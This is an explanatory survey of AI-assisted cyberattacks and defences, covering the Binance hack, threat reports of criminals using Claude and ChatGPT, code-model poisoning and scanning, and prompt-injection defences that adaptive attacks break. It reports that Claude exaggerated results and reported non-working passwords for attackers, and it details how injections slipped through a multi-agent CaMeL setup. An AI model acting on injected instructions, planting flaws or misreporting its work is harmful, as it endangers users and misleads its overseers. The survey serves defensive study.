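Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* Vibe Coding, overstates the connection between the hack and AI coding by blaming programmers who let AI write their code. The June victim was trying to install an AI coding tool, but the harmful program was the copy of Homebrew, and Binance caught that infection. The later infection came from a coding test for a fake job.

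Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element of the hack. The other steps relied on a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal says. He thinks too few people in security have considered what attackers could do with a victim's AI, after years of asking what they could do with their own.

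This seems right about the other steps. The novelty is smaller than it sounds, though, because the Nx malware had tried to use victims' own agents 14 months earlier. Segal claims, more carefully, that Binance is the first large incident in which the question arises from the public record. That may be true, but without knowing the mechanism, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether attackers who already controlled an engineer's computer needed the tool or merely found it convenient.

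### Criminals with their own accounts

Many criminals can ask a model for harmful output themselves, without hijacking anyone else's tool. In these cases it is usually clearer what the model produced, because the company that runs it can read the conversations. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and write ransom notes. The criminal attacked at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

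The same report describes a seller of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller charged $400 to $1,200 for programs developed with Claude, and Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built the core parts alone. If so, Claude supplied skills the seller lacked rather than only saving time. But Anthropic saw only part of the seller's work and could not tell what other help the seller had.

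OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from June 2025, describes a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to improve Windows malware and hid it in a copy of a tool for video gamers. OpenAI found no evidence that the malware had spread widely.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations by a group it linked to the Chinese state. Claude carried out an estimated 80–90% of the work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output.

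Malware can also request code from a model after it has reached a victim's computer. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian military hackers used in Ukraine. The program queried Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct for commands to collect system information and documents, then ran them. Tran and colleagues poisoned the same model in their experiments with code formatting. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, used Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code and make it harder for security software to recognise, but Google considered it experimental and not yet able to compromise a victim.

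Measured refusal rates vary greatly. *RMCBench* (2024) asked 11 models for malicious code, and they refused 28.71% of the requests on average. GPT-4 refused 35.73%. The rate for a single model can also depend on the setting. In Anthropic's November 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test but only about 78% in another, which used Claude Code. A model that doesn't refuse may still write malware that fails, so these rates don't measure how much working malware criminals obtain.

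### Propaganda written with ChatGPT

Propagandists also use chatbots as writing tools. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Record described the findings in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The Russian operators had set up a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents and presented them as leaks. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

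The difference in reach probably depended more on distribution than on ChatGPT's prose. Readers are more likely to believe a false document from an apparently independent institute than a comment from an unknown account, whether a person or a model wrote it. OpenAI could see what the operators asked ChatGPT for, but not how many readers changed their minds.

### Sabotage that looks like an ordinary bug

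None of these cases resembles the attack studied in most of the coding experiments, in which a model gives an innocent developer a working program with a hidden flaw. The Nx malware published its victims' secrets, the Cline attacker installed a visible program, and Binance's wallets lost money. A flaw planted in a login page would leave no comparable sign.

Suppose that attackers have planted flaws in *n* programs, and that people independently recognise each as sabotage with probability *d*. The chance that there is no known case is then

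(1 − d)ⁿ

If each planted flaw had a 50% chance (*d*) of becoming a known case, five planted flaws would leave only a 3% chance of no known cases, so the lack of cases would be reassuring. If *d* were 1%, even 100 planted flaws would leave a 37% chance of no known cases. The real value of *d* is unknown but probably low, because accidental flaws are so common. To show that a flaw was planted, an investigator would also need the text that the model read at the time, which the developer may not have kept.

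Victims may also have reasons to stay silent. Segal points out that to report the infection, an employee infected during a secret job interview would have to tell the employer about the interview. Segal does not claim that this happened at Binance. AI companies can monitor only their own services, so an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer may never appear in a threat report.

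Published accounts may exaggerate how much models contributed to the known incidents, even while other incidents go unrecognised. Several accounts of the Nx attack come from companies that sell security products, and an attack involving AI attracts more readers than another theft of npm tokens.

There is a good argument that covert flaws really are rare. A criminal who can steal passwords today has little reason to plant a flaw, wait for a developer to release it, and then hope to find it in use. This applies less to a state that wants lasting access to a particular company. Such a state can wait, and it gains most if nobody ever discovers the flaw.

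## Defences and how well they hold

A defender can act before training or adopting a model, inside the model, in the software around it, or on its output. No defence covers every attack. For example, a sandbox can contain a command that steals passwords, but it won't detect a missing check in a login page. Some remedies are narrower, such as reserving package names that models invent or proving that a library cannot crash.

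### Cleaning data and scanning models for poison

A developer can delete suspicious files before training a model on them. This takes little effort and catches obvious poison, but it misses poison that attackers hide in documentation, as in TrojanPuzzle, or disguise, as in CodeBreaker. Deleting all comments and documentation removes one hiding place, but also removes text that helps a model learn what code is for.

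Newer models can recognise much of the disguised code. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) used CodeBreaker's methods to make 150 vulnerable samples designed to get past GPT-4. GPT-4 found the flaw in 12% of them and GPT-5 mini in 94.67%. But every sample was vulnerable, so the test did not measure false alarms. In a training set like CodeBreaker's, with 160 poisoned files among 80,000, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 800 clean files.

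Someone who adopts a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. Yan and colleagues built a scanner called CodeScan for this situation. It only has to send the model unfinished code and read what comes back, and it doesn't need to know the trigger. It relies on a side effect of poisoning: once a poisoned model has the first token of the planted code, it tends to write the rest even without the trigger. The scan has four steps:

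1. The defender picks a type of vulnerability, such as cross-site scripting, and collects 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete securely.
2. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of each program and has the model continue. It repeats this with one token after another from a long list.
3. For each token, it compares the 20 continuations line by line, ignoring details such as variable names, and groups those with the same structure.
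4. If one structure keeps recurring, GPT-5 mini checks whether that code contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned.

In step 3, a group dominates if it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next group. Groups of 12, 5 and 3 would pass this test. If no group dominates, CodeScan measures how evenly the continuations are spread, using their entropy:

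H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of continuations in group i. With K groups, H reaches its maximum of log₂ K when all the groups are the same size. If H is above 85% of that maximum, CodeScan stops comparing and keeps only the lines the continuations had agreed on. For groups of 8, 7 and 5, H is about 98% of its maximum, so CodeScan would stop comparing.

Clean models also repeat themselves, so repetition alone does not show that a model is poisoned. After the word "month", for example, a clean model may list the twelve months whatever the program is about. BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for ordinary text, treats such repetition as a sign of poisoning and wrongly flagged 70.37% of the clean code models.

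The main test covered 111 models with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers had poisoned 84 of them using four published attacks, including TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker. CodeScan flagged all 84 and recovered the right flaw from 81. It also flagged two of the 27 clean models (7.41%), which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 2% to 23%. Scans of the poisoned models took 58 minutes on average. The researchers stopped any scan that reached six hours and counted the model as clean if CodeScan had found nothing by then.

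The main limitation is that the defender has to guess which flaws an attacker might have planted, and a model poisoned with any other flaw would pass. The main test covered three types of vulnerability and a smaller one covered two more. The tests did not include harmful tool calls like Kerkoporta's.

In these tests, an attacker who knew about CodeScan could hide the flaw from it only by making the attack unreliable. Using less poison did not help, because CodeScan found the planted code even at poison rates too low for the attack to work reliably. When the attacker taught one model three differently written versions of the same flaw, CodeScan missed one of them, but the model produced that version for only two of 20 prompts, even with five attempts at each.

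### Training models to rank instructions by source

Poison scanning does not protect a clean model from malicious instructions in the text it reads while working. Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection by obeying some sources and not others. In the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, the operator's instructions have the most authority, the user's have less, and text from tools and other outside sources has the least. StruQ retrains a model to treat the request and the data as separate channels. SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that ignores a planted instruction.

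Only someone who can train the model can use these methods. They also don't address attacks that contain no instruction, such as renamed variables or false documents, or attacks in which the instruction comes from a source the model is supposed to follow, such as a preference stored in a stolen account.

According to Maloyan and Namiot, attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against StruQ, and SecAlign cut the attack success rate from 96% to 2%. For the instruction hierarchy, they cite Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet blocked 88% of injections.

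*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Some defences target jailbreaks and others target prompt injection. The attacks all follow the same cycle of proposing texts, trying them on the defended system, scoring the results, and using the best to write new ones. In one version, a model learned to write better attacks through reinforcement learning, while in another a model repeatedly rewrote the most successful texts. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest to break the defences.

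These are the results for the main defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate the request from the data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Applies SecAlign's approach to agents | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted passages from untrusted ones | Above 95% |
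| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect and block suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model in the same way | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

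On a fixed set of attacks, MetaSecAlign had let through only 2%, and spotlighting and sandwiching as few as 1%. Many of the attacks that defeated the trained models imitated the operator's instructions, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models recognise roles mostly by how text is written. Zhan, Fang and colleagues similarly got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

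The instruction hierarchy was not among the 12 defences, so these results don't show how well it holds. In the GitInject experiments, newer models refused to follow a stranger's rule files, which suggests that training has helped, but those attacks did not adapt to the models.

### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

Suppose s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds. A test on n known attacks measures an average:

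fixed-test rate = (1/n) Σ s(aᵢ)

An attacker needs only the best attack they can find:

attacker's rate = max s(a)

A developer can bring the average attack success rate close to zero by blocking the known attacks in a test, while another attack still works nearly every time. This is likely if the developer trained the defence on attacks like those in the test. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

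Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request, which helps against text that distracts the model from it. This failed against an adapted attack that described the malicious action as a step the system required before it could carry out the request, because repeating the request gave the model another reason to take that step. The detectors failed for a similar reason. One successful text looked like an office policy that required deleting a temporary file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting, and a detector can't block every such note without also blocking many legitimate ones.

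Real attackers may succeed less often than these rates suggest. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and their attacks on detectors used each detector's confidence score as feedback. Someone who leaves a comment in a public file doesn't see how a stranger's assistant responds to it, but can often buy the same product and test the attack first. The adapted rates are therefore a better guide to the danger from a well-prepared attacker, while the fixed-test rates are a better guide to the danger from someone who copies an old attack. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against copied attacks.

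### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

Security bodies generally treat prompt injection as a risk to reduce rather than a bug that will be fixed. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that it may never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, ranks it first among the risks of language-model applications. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) summarises OWASP's advice that neither further training nor retrieving documents fully solves the problem. OWASP recommends several layers of protection, including minimal permissions and human approval for risky actions.

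Microsoft's security team takes a similar position, according to Huang and colleagues. It recommends keeping untrusted text separate and using fixed rules to block data from leaving the system. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives some idea of thinking inside the leading laboratories, because its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argue that no experiment can prove a defence robust, because the most a test can show is that it failed to break the defence. This is the researchers' view, not company policy, and it does not rule out a better-designed model. But all the practical advice is meant to limit the damage, on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

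### Limiting what an agent can do

Limits on an agent's actions work even when the model has followed the attacker's text, because other software enforces them.

| Limit | What it can stop | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Access to passwords and files elsewhere on the computer | Damage to whatever is inside, including the project | Setting it up, and tasks that need the real system |
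| Least privilege, or giving the agent only the permissions its job requires | Use of powers it doesn't have, such as publishing software | Misuse of the permissions it needs | Deciding what each job requires |
| Restricted network access | Sending stolen data out, or fetching a payload | Leaks through the sites it may still visit | Trouble installing packages and looking things up |
| Human approval | Commands that a person recognises as harmful | Commands that look routine | Time and attention |

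Several of the attacks on coding agents would have failed against one of these limits. A sandbox that blocked all network access, including domain name lookups, would have stopped 0DIN's attack on Claude Code from fetching its command or connecting to the attacker. In the Cline case, if the tokens used to publish releases had worked only for test versions, someone who stole them could not have reached most users.

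Human approval works only if people keep reading what they approve. Huang and colleagues compared seven tools that connect models to outside software, including Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI. Cursor normally asks before it runs a command, but its users get tired of clicking and may approve a whole batch at once, including a malicious command among many harmless edits. Cursor may also cut off part of a command on the screen. Another flaw in Cursor let an attacker change a tool's settings after the user had approved them, so one approval gave lasting access to the computer.

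Huang and colleagues rated the risk as low to medium for Claude Code, medium to high for Cursor and high for Cline. These ratings are judgements based largely on published reports, and vendors have fixed many of the flaws. A user's approval protects them only if it applies to the exact command or configuration that later runs.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, restricts an agent more precisely. It separates the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. Suppose someone asks an agent to send Julie a summary of a company's job applicants. The work then proceeds in three steps:

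1. A planning model sees only the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program to fetch the records, summarise them and message Julie.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the records and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against security rules.

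An applicant could hide an instruction in their record to email everyone's details to an outsider. The second model might follow it and write a strange summary, but it can't send an email, and the planning model never sees the instruction. The plan is already fixed when the untrusted text arrives, just as a database query with a placeholder is fixed before the customer's name is filled in. The security rules are still necessary because the plan might use a value from untrusted data, such as the recipient's address.

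In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives work to others. On a benchmark based on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. They had switched off the rules about where data may go, so this result comes only from separating planning from reading.

They also showed how an attack can get through. They put a malicious instruction in a database of job applicants and set up three agents, all using CaMeL and GPT-5.2. The first agent got the data from the second, summarised it, and pasted the summary into its instructions for the third, whose job was to send messages. The third agent's planning model treated everything from the first agent as its user's request, so it read the attacker's text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

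Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels between agents, which cut the attack success rate on the benchmark to 0.0%. The case also shows that a guarantee for one agent may not apply to a group of agents. It was hard to tell from the 0.2% average that there was a gap an attacker could deliberately exploit.

CaMeL makes some tasks harder, because the planner has to decide what to do before seeing the material. Maloyan and Namiot report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee. It therefore lowers the completion rate by at most 23 percentage points, and probably by less, since an unprotected agent would fail some of the tasks too. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs comparably to an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version, with its separate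 channels, also completed fewer tasks, but the reduction was modest for the strongest models.

A debugging agent may lose more than these averages suggest, because it often can't know its next step until it has read an error message. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, proposes designs that accept this kind of loss in exchange for security. As Willison quotes the paper, they deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

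### A flaw inside permitted work

Limits on an agent's actions do little against a subtle flaw in code that the user asked for. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a search page to a shop's website, and the agent reads a manipulated forum answer. It then writes code that pastes the visitor's text directly into a database query. Writing that code is part of the task, so the agent needs no forbidden permission, network connection or suspicious command. The damage comes later, outside the agent's sandbox, when the shop puts the page online and a stranger exploits the flaw.

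CaMeL has the same gap. The planner might correctly decide to read the forum answer, write the page and save it. But the second model has to read the answer to write the code, so the answer can still influence the code. A rule against saving anything derived from untrusted text would close the gap, but the agent could not then learn from documentation or other people's code. A false answer in a chatbot raises the same difficulty, since the user wants the chatbot to answer. The remaining protection is to check what the model produces.

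### Screening code for vulnerabilities

Munir and colleagues tested whether three of their detectors, used as automatic screens, could catch the vulnerable programs that models had written in response to insecure comments. The three were the static analyser Bandit, the tool that traces a visitor's input, and the small language model Phi-3.

| Screen | Share of vulnerable programs missed |
|---|---|
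| Bandit | 78.6–79.3% |
| Tracing the visitor's input | 67.9–68.6% |
| Phi-3 | 29.0–32.1% |
| All three together | 21.6–25.5% |

Even the best single screen missed about a third of the vulnerable programs. On average, 85% of the programs were vulnerable, so if all three screens missed 21.6% of those, about 18 of every 100 programs would be vulnerable and still pass all three.

The ranges come from two ways of deciding which programs were vulnerable. For the lower figures, the researchers used all five of their detectors, including the screens themselves. For the higher ones, they left out the screen they were testing. Neither method used human judgement, so the counts leave out any flaw that every detector missed and may include false alarms. The true share of missed flaws could be higher or lower.

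Phi-3 is also a weak reviewer by current standards. GPT-5 mini's success with CodeBreaker's disguised samples suggests that a newer model would catch more, although those samples are not directly comparable to the programs Munir and colleagues screened. A stronger reviewer costs more to run, and developers have to deal with its false alarms.

### Methods for writing secure code in the first place

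Some researchers try to reduce the number of flaws in generated code before it is screened. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested three such methods. SVEN adds learned numbers to the start of a model's input to steer it towards secure code. SafeCoder trains the model on secure examples. PromSec repeatedly repairs code and rewrites the prompt until a static analyser stops finding flaws.

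The researchers changed the comments and descriptions in the prompts in two main ways. One reversed security advice, for example by turning "validate inputs" into "disable input validation". The other rewrote instructions as a beginner's informal questions, without asking for anything insecure. Each task came with tests of whether the program worked and whether it was secure. These are the shares of expected outputs that passed both kinds of test:

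| Method | Original prompts | Reversed advice | Informal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The paper's headline range for secure, working code under attack is higher, at 3.4–17.6%. By the paper's definition, code counts towards that range only if it passes these same tests and also satisfies two static analysers and GPT-4o. The range can't be higher under that definition, because extra checks can't increase the number of programs that pass. The test results alone are therefore the safer guide.

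The results were poor even with the original prompts, so the altered prompts explain only part of the failure. The underlying models, including CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were also old or small, and a stronger model would probably write more working code. But the test still shows that a method can satisfy a static analyser without producing useful programs. With the original prompts, CodeQL passed 98.5% of PromSec's output, although 60.0% of it did not work. With informal questions, CodeQL passed 99.6% of the output, and 76.0% of it did not work.

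### Comments that mislead an AI reviewer

A language model can infer a program's purpose better than a static analyser can, but it also reads the comments, which an attacker may have written. *ALIBI* (2026) tested AI vulnerability detectors with comments tailored to mislead them. The comments consistently caused detectors of several designs to drop vulnerabilities that they had correctly reported without them.

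In one example, a program used part of a data structure without checking that it existed, which could crash the program or possibly let an attacker run code. According to a comment in the code, another part of the software guaranteed that it existed. In the detector, models played several roles in a debate. The one acting as a security researcher objected that the guarantee might not always hold. The one acting as the code's author cited the comment, and a review board was convinced. Adding more reviewers did not help here, because the decisive evidence was a claim that none of them had checked.

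An attacker can use comments to lead one model to write a flaw and another to accept it. The false approval in the GitInject experiments relied partly on such a comment.

A team could remove the comments before an AI review. That would block this attack, but it would also hide honest explanations and probably cause more false alarms. Reviewing the code with and without comments would preserve those explanations, and any flaw the reviewer reports only when the comments are missing would deserve a closer look. This roughly doubles the work of reviewing, and it doesn't help against misleading names, which stay in the code when the comments are removed.
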